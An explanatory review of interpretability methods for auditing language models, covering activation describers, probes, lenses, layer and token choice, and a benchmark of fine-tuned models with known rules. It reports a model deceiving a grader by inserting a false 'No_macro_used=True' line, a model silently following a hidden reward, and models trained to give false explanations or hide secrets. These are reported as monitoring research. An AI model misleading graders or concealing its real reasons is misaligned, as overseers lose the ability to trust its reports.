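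The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look, because the activations may not have contained the facts in a readable form. In a follow-up with more made-up people, a linear probe trained on the activations got only 18–38% right, about the same as describing models trained on the same kind of data. The study used models of about 8 billion parameters and did not test Activation Oracles or NLAs.

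Later work on these methods largely accepts the problem. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says that oracles are hard to evaluate because they can recover the surrounding text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model given the full text would probably do well on all five tests they used to track what NLA descriptions reveal. Their audit of the scoring biases has a related weakness. The describing model started as a copy of the test model, so its weights already contained what the test model had learned about the biases. That is convenient for an auditor, but the describing model may have named the biases from its weights rather than from the activation.

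Fine-tuned models provide a cleaner test. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied the same NLA to three versions of one base model, each trained to hint at a different secret word. Its descriptions contained a different answer for each model. The prompt and the describing model's background knowledge were the same each time, so neither can explain the difference.

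In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned version's and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of their test models.

Descriptions of activations can also reveal information that prompting the model does not bring out. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen3-8B had to identify hidden attributes of a text, such as the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. With nearly all of the 32 wordings of the request that the researchers tried, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when it read the essay itself.

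### Described facts and decision factors

Even a true description that comes from the activation may be unrelated to the decision. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction shows only that a text is enough to identify the activation. The text could still be wrong about what the activation does.

The toy activation used earlier to explain gradients shows how the loss can favour the wrong facts. It holds three numbers, for whether the car is used, whether it is a BMW and whether it is black, and only the first affects the decision. Suppose each is 1 for half of all cars, independently of the others. A text that gives the brand and colour lets the reconstructor get two numbers exactly and guess 0.5 for the third, so it explains 67% of the variance. A text that gives only whether the car is used explains 33%. If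 there were room for only two facts, any two would explain 67%, so training would not favour including whether the car is used.

Copying is a bigger problem with short prompts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on activations from contexts longer than the 500-token limit, so the describing model could not copy everything, though it sometimes quoted whole sentences. The car prompt is only about 60 tokens long, so the describing model could copy all of it. The reconstructor began as a copy of the target's lower layers, so it could recompute much of the activation from the copied prompt. The description would then list all ten fields without identifying which one matters.

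*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) audited 1,517 individual claims from a public NLA, but the audit doesn't show whether the claims describe the model's later computation, because its definition of a faithful claim expressly excludes that question.

An intervention can test for influence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edit a description, run both versions through the reconstructor and take the difference v. They then add it to the original activation with a chosen strength α:

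v = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

h_new = h + α‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Given a couplet's first line ending in "grab it", Opus 4.6 normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description of the model's activations, replacing the rabbit with a mouse and changing related words to match. Steering with this edit worked about half the time, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". But adding a direction built from texts about mice might make "mouse" more likely in any context.

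A second experiment is harder to explain this way, and it involves something close to a yes-or-no decision. The user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd one. The NLA descriptions referred to the reward for even numbers. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered at a single token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than when they steered in a random direction.

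This is the best evidence that an NLA description can name a decision factor. Sampling can also identify this factor with a single edit that removes the formula. The behaviour was fragile. It depended on the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

In one audit, Opus 4.6 used a rigged tool that returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and it reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions only suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. The researchers confirmed this with an attribution graph, in which the model's own earlier answer outweighed the tool's. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive, though an auditor who searched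 the descriptions for "deception" could easily have concluded that it had.

### Use in monitoring

Anthropic has used NLAs to audit models before release. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the researchers examined a training task whose instructions prohibited macros, a kind of programming shortcut. The model used one anyway and added the false line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The NLA descriptions referred to a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it, which suggested a reason for the line that did not appear in the model's own text.

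In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks fully and towards safety work that could bring benefits within 6 to 18 months. One reason for the shift is that written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey writes that this concern makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that read a model's activations directly.

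The compute needed to generate descriptions also limits how much of a model's activity NLAs can cover. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of the 60-token car prompt at one layer would take about 30,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens, so someone has to choose which parts to read.

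## How accuracy varies across layers and token positions

Lenses, probes and describing models all read activations from particular layers and token positions, which researchers have to choose. A poor choice can miss information that the model has. Accuracy usually rises through the first half of the network and then changes little until the last few layers. The choice of token position can affect accuracy as much as the choice of layer.

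### Why accuracy rises, levels off and sometimes falls

At the bottom of the network, the activation at each position contains only that position's own token, so a probe there cannot detect whether a sentence is true. Attention has to bring the words together and the MLPs have to combine them, which takes several layers. Later layers only add to the residual stream, so earlier results stay in it unless a later layer cancels them. This is why accuracy tends to level off instead of peaking sharply.

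Late layers prepare the next word, and what they add can interfere with other information. Suppose a fact moves the activation by +1 or −1 along some direction, and everything else varies along that direction with a standard deviation of 1. A probe that reads the sign is right 84% of the time. If late layers double the standard deviation, its accuracy falls to 69%. A probe trained at that layer can often find a direction with less interference, so accuracy usually falls less than this. It shouldn't fall when the fact is the next word itself, like the car model's yes or no at the final colon.

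*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used a probe to predict which prompts would derail a model with 70 billion parameters, and found that accuracy rose across the earlier layers and then levelled off. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, was 63% at layer 0, 74% at layer 20 and 83–87% from layer 36 to layer 76. The same kind of probe reached 72% when trained, as a control, on a much smaller model that had read the prompts but never produced the responses. Testing only layer 20 would therefore have suggested that the large model's activations revealed almost nothing beyond the prompt.

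*How Much is Left?* (2026) found a similar curve when predicting how many more tokens Qwen3-4B would write. The error fell mostly across the middle third of the layers, then stayed at around 80 tokens.

Accuracy rarely peaks at the last layer, and the depth of the best layer varies by model family. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found the best layer about 70% of the way through Qwen3 models and about 50% of the way through Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models.

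The best layer also depends on the task. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) used probes to detect false answers and found that the best depth was typically 58% of the way through the model's layers for trivia questions, 69% for school mathematics and 83% for medical questions. A layer that works for one property is therefore only a rough guide to which layer will work for another.

A probe that reads every layer at once avoids the need to choose one. In *How Much is Left?*, such a probe had a lower error than any single-layer probe. However, all-layer probes need more labels. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, compared the two kinds of probe on 20 models. For a model with 7 billion parameters, their all-layer probe has 100,352 weights, while a probe that reads one layer at the last token has 3,584. The smaller probe got close to its best accuracy with fewer labels,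 but the larger one was more accurate than the smaller one when labels were plentiful.

### When late layers make the answer worse

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave an early warning about late layers. They gave language models prompts containing labelled examples of a task, such as judging the sentiment of financial news, followed by a new case to classify. In some prompts, every example had a wrong label. They used the logit lens to read the model's answer at each layer, which amounts to switching off all later layers.

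In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, accuracy was similar with correct and incorrect examples until about layer 13 or 14. After that, it rose with correct examples and fell with incorrect ones. The table gives averages over 14 datasets.

| Parts switched off after layer 16 | Accuracy with wrong examples | Accuracy with correct examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Attention | 47.6% | 64.5% |
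| MLPs | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| Both | 47.7% | 64.0% |

Attention in the late layers caused almost all the damage by copying the false labels from earlier in the prompt. Removing five attention heads (the separate units of an attention step) closed 38.9% of the gap between correct and incorrect examples. The effect was much smaller in other models. Switching off the late layers raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points in GPT2-XL and by 0.9 points in GPT-NeoX, which is within the margin of error.

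The middle layers gave better answers, but the model's final answer was wrong, partly because of the false labels, which changed the answer only in the later layers. If an auditor trying to explain the decision stopped at layer 12, they would see a more accurate answer but miss the reason the model didn't give it.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) studied models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes usually still recovered the correct answer, especially in the middle layers. The best kind of probe closed 89% of the AUROC gap between prompts with and without truthful answers.

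Probes from later layers generalized less well to the "Bob" prompts, probably because activations there increasingly reflect what the model is about to say. Mallen and colleagues therefore used validation data to choose the earliest layer at which a probe was informative. That rule suits a search for the truth, but later layers would be better for predicting the model's decision.

### Which token to read

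The last token is a common place to read activations because attention only carries information forwards. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites earlier findings that averaging over all positions works less well, because the average includes tokens that came before the relevant information. It also cites a comparison in which the exact words of the answer were the best place to detect false answers, better than the last prompt token or the last generated one. But those words are difficult to find automatically and don't exist until the model has answered.

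The best layer can also depend on the token position. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to tell whether an answer came from the prompt or from the model's memory. In Llama-3.1-8B, layer 14 contributed most at the last token of the name the question was about, and layer 16 at the first generated token. In Mistral-7B, the layers were 14 and 19. Choosing a layer at one position and reusing it at another could therefore miss the best layer.

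Sometimes the exact token hardly matters. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compared several markers between the user's message and the model's reply, and probes trained at each one had essentially the same direction. In Gemma-3-27B, averaging activations over the words of the task did visibly worse. Activations at the markers can reflect the full message, while those at most task words can reflect only the text up to that point.

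### Using a lens to choose the place

Dimofte and colleagues looked for a way to choose the layer and position without labels. They studied GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B moving through a grid maze. At each step, the model wrote out its reasoning and then answered up, down, left or right. The researchers cut off the reasoning at a given token and made the model answer immediately, to find out which move it favoured at that point. They then used probes to predict that move from the activation at the same token.

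Their measure, which they call loudness, uses the Jacobian lens, whose output is a probability for every word. They make a list V of words related to the topic, here 446 tokens to do with direction, and add up the probabilities:

loudness(x) = log Σ lens(x)ᵥ, summed over every word v in V

Loudness is the natural log of the total probability that the lens assigns to the direction words, so a total of 50% gives a loudness of −0.7 and a total of 1% gives −4.6. Dimofte and colleagues choose the layer with the highest average loudness, then the loudest positions at that layer. For GPT-OSS-20B, they used layer 15 and the 20 loudest tokens in each piece of reasoning. Removing a random fifth of the direction words never changed the chosen layer.

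They checked the choice by training a probe at every layer. The table shows the balanced accuracy of linear probes for GPT-OSS-20B. Guessing would score 25%.

| Layer (of 24) | Loudest positions | Random positions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69.6% | 57.8% |
| 8 | 71.8% | 58.5% |
| 11 | 79.5% | 65.4% |
| 12 (middle) | 79.8% | 65.8% |
| 15 (loudest) | 80.0% | 65.6% |
| 17 (best) | 81.8% | 66.8% |
| 20 | 80.0% | 64.3% |
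| 22 | 79.5% | 64.0% |

Accuracy barely changed from layer 11 to layer 20. The loudest layer was in this range, 1.8 points below the best layer, but so was the middle layer, which is much simpler to choose. In Qwen, the loudest layer was also the best for probes with a small neural network, at 62.6% compared with 59.5% for the middle layer. However, the researchers measured loudness at only nine of Qwen's 40 layers.

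Loudness was more useful for choosing positions. At every layer, probes on the loudest positions beat probes on random ones, by 12 to 16 points for GPT-OSS-20B and by up to 25 points for Qwen. Part of this advantage came from training on the loud positions, but a linear probe trained on random positions in GPT-OSS-20B also scored higher on loud positions (75.1%) than on random ones (65.5%).

Dimofte and colleagues conclude that positions matter more than layers. That holds among reasonable layers, where accuracy differs by about two points. A very bad layer lowers accuracy about as much as a random position does, since accuracy at layer 6 was only 69.3% even for the loudest tokens.

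The loudest tokens were direction words such as "UP", which alone could have explained why accuracy rose with loudness. But accuracy still rose with loudness after the researchers removed every word on the list and the two tokens on either side. Many of the loudest remaining tokens were commas, brackets and digits in paths such as "(1,7)->(2,7)", where the model was working out a move without naming it. Probes trained and tested on the loudest token of each sentence scored 60.6%, compared with 58.0% for the common rule of thumb of reading the punctuation at the end of each sentence.

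The lens itself was little use for predicting the model's move. When Dimofte and colleagues predicted the move whose word the lens ranked highest, they were right 26.6% of the time at layer 15 of GPT-OSS-20B, barely above chance, and 33.2% of the time at layer 27 of Qwen. In the middle layers of GPT-OSS-20B, the lens ranked "DOWN" highest at 73–88% of positions, whatever move the model was about to make. The lens can therefore show where the model is processing directions, but identifying which direction it favours requires a trained probe.

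A sweep needs labels at every candidate position, and here each label required a separate forced answer. Measuring loudness needs no labels, but it requires fitting a Jacobian lens, which took most of the study's estimated 90 hours of computing on a single chip. Once fitted, the lens can be used for any topic, though the evidence so far covers only one topic in one kind of maze. A test of loudness on the maze's layout was inconclusive because even trained probes could barely read the layout.

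An auditor would also have to name the topic before making a word list. Loudness measures how much the model is processing a topic, which can differ from how much the topic affects the answer. In the car example, words about condition would probably be loud near "used" even if the rule didn't depend on condition.

### Choosing the best layer on the test data

The highest score in a sweep is partly luck, and it can be well above the probe's true accuracy. Suppose the probes at all 26 layers of the small Gemma 2 model have a true accuracy of 75%, and a researcher tests each on 100 cases. Each score would have a standard error of about 4.3 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 26 would score about 83% on average. With 1,000 cases per probe, the best would score about 78%.

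Searching over positions as well inflates the best score further. With all 1,560 combinations of layer and position for the car prompt, and 100 test cases, the best score would average about 89%. In practice, predictions from neighbouring layers tend to be right and wrong on the same cases, so the inflation is smaller than these figures suggest. But the bias is always upward, so the final accuracy has to be measured on separate cases.

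Small tests can mislead people about tools in the same way. Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent try variations of their auditing methods, at first on only four test models at a time. The same code scored 83.5% in one run and 77.3% in another, so the agent switched to 40 models.

### Layers and positions used in audits

In a pilot study, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it (*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, 2025). When the secret word was "smile", the logit lens gave it the highest probabilities around layers 30 to 37, often at tokens where the next word was easy to predict, such as "a" or "the". They therefore applied the logit lens at layer 32 and averaged the probabilities over the whole response.

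The larger follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, used three kinds of secret:

| Secret | Model | Layer | Depth | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word | Gemma 2 9B | 32 of 42 | 76% | Markers that open the model's reply |
| The user's gender | Gemma 2 9B | 23 of 42 | 55% | "I", "my" and similar words in the user's message |
| An encoded instruction | Llama 3.3 70B | 50 of 80 | 63% | The encoded text |

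The researchers chose the two Gemma layers by experiment and tuned their settings on separate validation data. For Llama they used layer 50, the only one with a public SAE. That layer may not have been the best for the logit lens, so the results for this secret could understate how well the lens can work.

The two Gemma layers are nine apart, although both models started from the same original. Choosing the positions also required knowing what kind of secret to expect. An auditor who didn't suspect that the secret was the user's gender would have no reason to read the activations at the word "my". The prompt also matters, because a model asked directly for the secret can refuse without using it, and then there may be nothing to find at any layer or position.

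The logit lens failed on the car models even though Zhong and colleagues gave their auditor its output from all 26 layers, so the choice of layer can't explain the failure. They applied the lens only at the final colon, and another position might in principle have worked better. But a lens at the token "used" could still show words about condition that don't affect the answer. Gradients and RelP score every input token, so they don't require choosing a position.

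## A controlled comparison on models with a known decision rule

The model that recommends used cars is one of 720 small models that Zhong and colleagues trained, each with a known decision rule. Every auditor receives the same ten answers from a model, either alone or with the output of one tool, so the benchmark measures what each tool adds to sampling. Auditors predicted a model's other decisions slightly better with gradient attribution than with the answers alone. Lenses, SAE features and circuit tracing gave no reliable improvement. A program with no access to activations gave part of the improvement that gradients did, so some of the advantage of gradients may come from better use of the ten answers.

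### How the comparison works

Each model decides whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request to an AI system violates a policy. Every case has ten named fields, five with two possible values and five with whole numbers. For example, a film has a genre, a language and a running time, and a policy case has fields for whether logging is on and how risky the request is.

To make a rule, Zhong and colleagues pick one to four fields at random and build a decision tree, a series of questions that ends in a yes or a no. Every path through the tree includes one question about each chosen field. They split numeric fields near the median and assign the final answers at random, provided that between 40% and 60% of cases get a yes.

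Each rule had its own copy of the small Gemma 2 model, fine-tuned on 100,000 cases. The cases used about 1,000 different wordings, and the test used a wording that was not among them. A copy was kept only if it followed its rule on more than 95% of 2,000 new cases.

The models also differ in what they learned to say about their decisions:

- **No explanation:** the training data contains only cases and answers.
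- **True explanations:** each answer comes with a short reason that names the fields in the rule.
- **False explanations:** each answer is correct, but the reason comes from another rule that uses none of the same fields.

In one example of a false explanation, the real rule flags a request when oversight is low, logging is off and the risk score is above 70, but the model's stated reason is that the user is unauthorized, the request is complex and the user's trust score is low. Zhong and colleagues trained 20 models for each combination of topic, number of fields and type of explanation.

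The auditor consists of two language models. GPT-5.1 reads ten random cases with the audited model's answers, plus any tool output, and writes a rule. GPT-4.1 then applies that rule to 90 other cases. GPT-5.1 is prompted for a simple rule but is not told that the true rule is a tree.

### Accuracy and field F1

The table shows averages over 240 models for each type of explanation, as percentages. Tree voting and nearest neighbor are simple programs that use the ten answers without a language model. Nearest neighbor copies the answer of the most similar case among the ten.

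| Method | Accuracy, no explanation | Accuracy, true explanations | Accuracy, false explanations | F1, no explanation | F1, true explanations | F1, false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 | 75.7 | 75.6 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 | 71.4 | 73.7 |
| Tree voting | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 70.7 |
| Prefill | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 | 80.5 | 56.2 |
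| Sampling alone | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 | 60.1 | 64.2 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 | 58.2 | 64.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 | 60.4 | 65.1 |
| Similarity to input tokens | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 | 62.4 | 61.6 | 63.4 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 | 57.0 | 65.6 |
| Nearest neighbor | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.0 | – | – | – |

With no explanation, RelP's lead over sampling is 4.7 percentage points, or about four more correct predictions out of 90. The 90% confidence intervals extend about two points either side for most methods, so RelP's interval does not overlap with sampling's, but the interval for plain gradients does. Because all methods were tested on the same models and samples, the differences between them should be more certain than these separate intervals suggest.

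RelP also beat sampling when Zhong and colleagues trained more car models with other prompt formats. Across three formats and three types of explanation, it scored higher in all nine comparisons, by 1.1 to 6.3 points. These results establish fairly well that RelP beats sampling on models of this kind, but not by how much.

The other white-box tools mostly scored within about a point of sampling. Circuit tracing did slightly worse, scoring 1.7 points below sampling with no explanation and 2.3 points below with true explanations. Zhong and colleagues also tried four other ways of choosing SAE features, and all gave similar results.

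Prefill was the best method for models with true explanations but did worse than sampling for models with false ones. When explanations were false, the prefill auditor's wrong guesses were fields from the model's false reason more often than expected by chance (21.8% of the relevant count, compared with 15.2%). RelP's auditor showed no clear tendency to do this.

Even with true reasons, the auditor was only 81.8% accurate. It read only ten tokens of each reason, which would often cut off a reason that names three or four fields. Each reason also covers only one case's path through the tree. An auditor who let the model write more would probably do better.

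Prefill also scored 1.4 points above sampling on models that had never learned to give reasons. Zhong and colleagues note that these models sometimes gave useful reasons anyway. Plain gradients scored only 1.5 points higher than asking for a reason.

Tree voting doesn't use explanations, but its accuracy still varies from 76.3% to 78.5% between the columns because the researchers drew new random rules for each group of models. Other differences of about two points may therefore also be unrelated to explanations. Prefill's drop from 81.8% to 73.1% is much larger.

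### Larger rules and more samples

For models with no explanation, RelP's advantage in naming the right fields grows with the size of the rule, but its advantage in accuracy does not.

| Fields in the rule | Accuracy, sampling | Accuracy, RelP | F1, sampling | F1, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% | 92.5% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% | 75.5% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% | 44.5% | 67.9% |
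| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% | 34.0% | 56.7% |

Ten answers are usually enough to find a one-field rule but far too few for a four-field one. Nearest neighbor scores 59.0% on four-field rules, better than GPT-5.1 with samples alone and only 1.8 points below GPT-5.1 with RelP.

Auditors with RelP fail mainly by leaving fields out. On four-field rules, 81% of the fields they name are correct, but they name only 46% of the correct fields. For auditors with samples alone, the figures are 50% and 28%.

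With only three samples, RelP leads sampling by about 10 points when explanations are absent or false. The gap narrows with more samples, but the ranking of the methods stays about the same up to 50.

The number of fields in a tree can overstate how hard the rule is. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 of the car models and found that a single field fully reproduced the answers for 10 of the 20 two-field rules and 2 of the 20 three-field rules. In one three-field tree, only the car's condition affected the answer, and every method found that field.

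The requirement for balanced answers explains much of this. With two evenly split fields, each of the four combinations covers about a quarter of cases, so exactly two must give a yes. There are six ways to choose those two. If both branches split the second field the same way, one field alone decides the answer in four of the six. In the other two, the answer depends on whether the two conditions match.

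A rule such as "used and white" can't occur in the benchmark, because only about a quarter of cars would meet it. Excluding such rules probably favors gradient methods. If a car is neither used nor white, changing only one of those conditions doesn't change the answer, so gradients can miss both. When the answer instead depends on whether two conditions match, changing either one always changes the answer. Real decisions often require several conditions at once, so gradients may do worse on them than on the benchmark.

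### A limit on what any tool can add

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can improve predictions. Write D for the ten cases and answers, V for any explanation from the model, W for the tool's output, X for a new case and Y for the model's answer to it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets, which also knows X. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √( I(Y; W | D, V, X) / 2 )

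The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much the tool's output reveals about the model's answer to someone who already has the samples, the explanation and the new case. If the output reveals nothing further, the gain is zero, which can happen when the model has already stated its rule correctly.

The proof takes four steps. Let p be the probability of a yes without the tool's output and q the probability with it.

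1. The best predictor chooses the more likely answer, so it is right with probability 1/2 + |p − 1/2| without the tool and 1/2 + |q − 1/2| with it.
2. The gain is the average difference between these two, which is at most the average of |q − p|.
3. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, states that |q − p| is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence between the two predictions.
4. The average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, and the average KL is the conditional mutual information.

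The bound is loose when a tool is very informative. A tool that revealed a completely uncertain yes-or-no answer would provide ln 2 (about 0.69) nats of mutual information. The bound would then allow a gain of 59 percentage points, although the largest possible gain is 50. A gain of 4.7 points for the best predictor would require only 0.0044 nats, less than 1% of the information in that answer.

The bound also applies only to the best possible predictor, and GPT-5.1 is not one. A tool could raise GPT-5.1's accuracy without adding any information about the model, by highlighting a pattern already present in the ten answers. The bound therefore can't show that RelP's measured gain came from information inside the model.

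### What the tools' scores depend on

To test the tools without relying on GPT-5.1, Zhong and colleagues turned each tool's output into a score for every field. For RelP and gradients, the score is the sum over the field's tokens. For the logit lens, it is the score of the field's name, and for SAE features it is based on how often labels mention the field.

They then asked what explains the variation in these scores across 80 car models with no explanations. They first predicted each score from the field's identity alone, then added the field's value, and finally whether the rule used the field. Each step increases R², the share of the variation explained. A useful score should depend mainly on whether the rule uses the field.

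The first three columns of figures below cover the five fields with two possible values. The last column covers all ten fields and gives the average AUROC for distinguishing models that use a field from models that ignore it, where 0.50 is chance.

| Score | R² from field identity | Added by field value | Added by use in the rule | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.555 | 0.90 |
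| Plain gradients | 0.053 | 0.020 | 0.190 | 0.85 |
| Logit lens | 0.468 | 0.002 | 0.023 | 0.50 |
| SAE features ranked by strength | 0.102 | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.51 |
| SAE features ranked by rarity | 0.329 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.51 |
| SAE features ranked by attribution | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.50 |

The logit lens scores depend mostly on the field's name, as the lens's output for the car example suggested. None of the three factors explains much of the scores for SAE features ranked by attribution, perhaps because the labels in that list almost never mention cars.

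RelP's AUROC ranges from 0.81 for the year to 0.98 for color and condition. Its scores therefore differ systematically between models that use a field and models that ignore it, which is good evidence that they contain information about the rule. This result is also the best support for the idea that gradients succeed because they respond to what the model uses.

The logit lens has an oddly low AUROC of 0.22 for color, meaning that the word "color" tends to score higher in models that ignore color than in models that use it. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to a bias from before fine-tuning. It could also be partly due to chance, because the ten scores from each model share one rule, so there are far fewer independent observations than scores.

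The analysis includes no field scores for circuit tracing, so it can't show whether circuit tracing failed because its output contained nothing about the rule or because GPT-5.1 couldn't find the relevant information in 200,000 tokens of text. The results for lenses and SAEs also depend on how the researchers turned long lists into ten numbers. A different summary might preserve more information, although none of the versions they tried did.

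### Predicting as well without looking inside

Tree voting tests how much an auditor can learn from the ten answers alone. The program generates 200,000 random decision trees, 50,000 each with one, two, three and four fields. It discards every tree that disagrees with any of the ten answers, then predicts each new case by a majority vote of the remaining trees. If each tree had an independent 1/1,024 chance of matching all ten answers, about 200 trees would survive.

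The program predicted better than GPT-5.1 did from the same ten answers. With no explanation, it scored 77.1%, 2.1 points above sampling, which is almost half of RelP's 4.7-point lead over sampling. With true explanations, it closed about half of the gap between sampling and RelP. With false explanations, it closed nearly all of it, scoring 78.5% compared with 78.7% for RelP.

Part of RelP's gain could therefore come from correcting GPT-5.1's poor use of the samples. A list of likely fields makes GPT-5.1 less likely to choose a complicated rule that happens to fit ten cases. The program avoids such rules by averaging over many trees.

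The comparison favors the program in one respect, because the researchers gave it the form of the rule. GPT-5.1 had to consider every kind of rule, as a real auditor would. Tree voting would be less useful if, for instance, a loan decision depended on a weighted sum of income and debt.

In the no-explanation condition, RelP beats tree voting by 3.8 points on two-field rules, 4.7 on three-field rules and 2.6 on four-field rules, while tree voting is slightly ahead on one-field rules. RelP also has a higher field F1, at 78.4% compared with 68.0%. The F1 scores are not strictly comparable because tree voting doesn't name fields, so the researchers counted a field as named if the surviving trees used it more often than the average field.

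The AUROC results show that RelP's output contains information about the rule, but they don't show how much it adds for an auditor who already uses the samples well. One could test this by giving RelP's scores to the tree program, for example by weighting trees more heavily if they use high-scoring fields. If accuracy then rose well above both 77.1% and 79.7%, the scores would be adding information that the samples lack.

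In the benchmark's code documentation, Zhong and colleagues list tree voting as a method that uses gradients, but the paper's description of it mentions only the ten answers. The argument here depends on the paper's description being right.

### What the benchmark makes easy or leaves out

The main comparison did not include trained probes. Training a probe for each field would require labels and probably more than ten cases, so it would not fit easily into this design. The comparison also leaves out models that describe activations, so it doesn't rank every technique in current use.

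The models suit gradient attribution in some ways, because every possible factor has a name and its own tokens. Adding up the token scores for each factor gives the list an auditor needs. Zhong and colleagues warn that their positive result may be harder to reproduce in real audits because of this close match between tokens and factors.

Gradients may also benefit from the form of their output. RelP gives ten numbers per car and an average, while the logit lens gives 1,300 entries per car. GPT-5.1's prompt also includes a note that fields with higher RelP scores are more likely to be in the rule.

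The researchers did not train new lenses, SAEs or transcoders for the fine-tuned models, partly because of the cost and partly because training an SAE on the models' own cases might reveal more of their answers and give it an unfair advantage over sampling. The results therefore apply to publicly available SAEs and transcoders, and tools made for a particular model might do better.

Zhong and colleagues tried hard to make the other tools work. Several times, changing a prompt seemed to make a tool succeed on a few test examples, but the apparent improvements either came from selective reading or were not statistically significant. A better version of one of these tools might still succeed.

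### An automated search for a better auditor

The researchers also had an AI agent, Claude Code, look for a better auditing method. Starting from an auditor that combined plain gradients with prefill, the agent tested changes on car models with no explanations. It tried 78 variants in about 25.5 hours for about $600. The table compares the best version with RelP alone.

| Models | Accuracy, RelP | Accuracy, best version | F1, RelP | F1, best version |
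|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, no explanation | 80.7% | 82.7% | 80.1% | 85.0% |
| Films and policy cases, no explanation | 79.2% | 80.6% | 77.5% | 80.5% |
| All topics, false explanations | 78.7% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 77.5% |

The gains in accuracy are small and mostly within the margin of error. The gains in F1 are more convincing, and both carried over to models the agent had not used for development.

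An early improvement, replacing plain gradients with RelP, added 0.8 points. Most later improvements helped GPT-5.1 make better use of the information it already had. The agent gave it a short list of single-field rules with cutoffs that fit the ten answers well, and told it to start with one or two fields and check its rule against every case. The agent also used RelP to improve prefill. If one field clearly had the highest score, the prefill named it, as in "yes, because the price".

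The agent tried and dropped more than 45 other ideas, including SAE features, attention weights, the logit lens and probing classifiers. This is weak evidence against probes, since the agent had little time for each idea and could use only ten cases per model.

At one point the agent proposed changing field values and querying the model again, which would have shown directly whether a field mattered. The researchers stopped it because the benchmark doesn't allow new inputs. This restriction keeps the comparison fair, but it excludes what is probably the strongest black-box method for these models.

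The example with color, horsepower and drivetrain shows that scoring the right fields highest is not always enough to recover the rule. The best version gave drivetrain an average RelP score of 14.2, horsepower 12.4 and color 7.7, ahead of 6.3 for the next field. GPT-5.1 still left out horsepower, because a rule using only the other two fit most of the ten cases and it had been instructed to start simple.

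### Retraining the models more gently

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can damage its other abilities, and a damaged model may be a poor test of interpretability tools. Wang and colleagues measured this damage in the 80 car models with no explanations. On average, the models scored 85.7% as high as the original Gemma model on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality. A judge model could also tell their written reasoning on mathematics problems from the original's about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

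The original training made the correct answer more likely. Wang and colleagues retrained the models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to make the correct one more likely relative to the wrong one. They kept the rules, the number of examples and the 95% accuracy requirement the same. Larger rules were harder to train into the models, and 13 of the 20 four-field models needed stronger settings than the default.

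Retraining repaired much of the damage. For the models with four-field rules, which were the most damaged, the MT-Bench score rose from 5.9 to 6.9, compared with 7.5 for the original Gemma model. The judge could identify the retrained models' reasoning only 53–58% of the time. Before retraining, one model wrote nothing after "yes, because", but its retrained version gave a reason.

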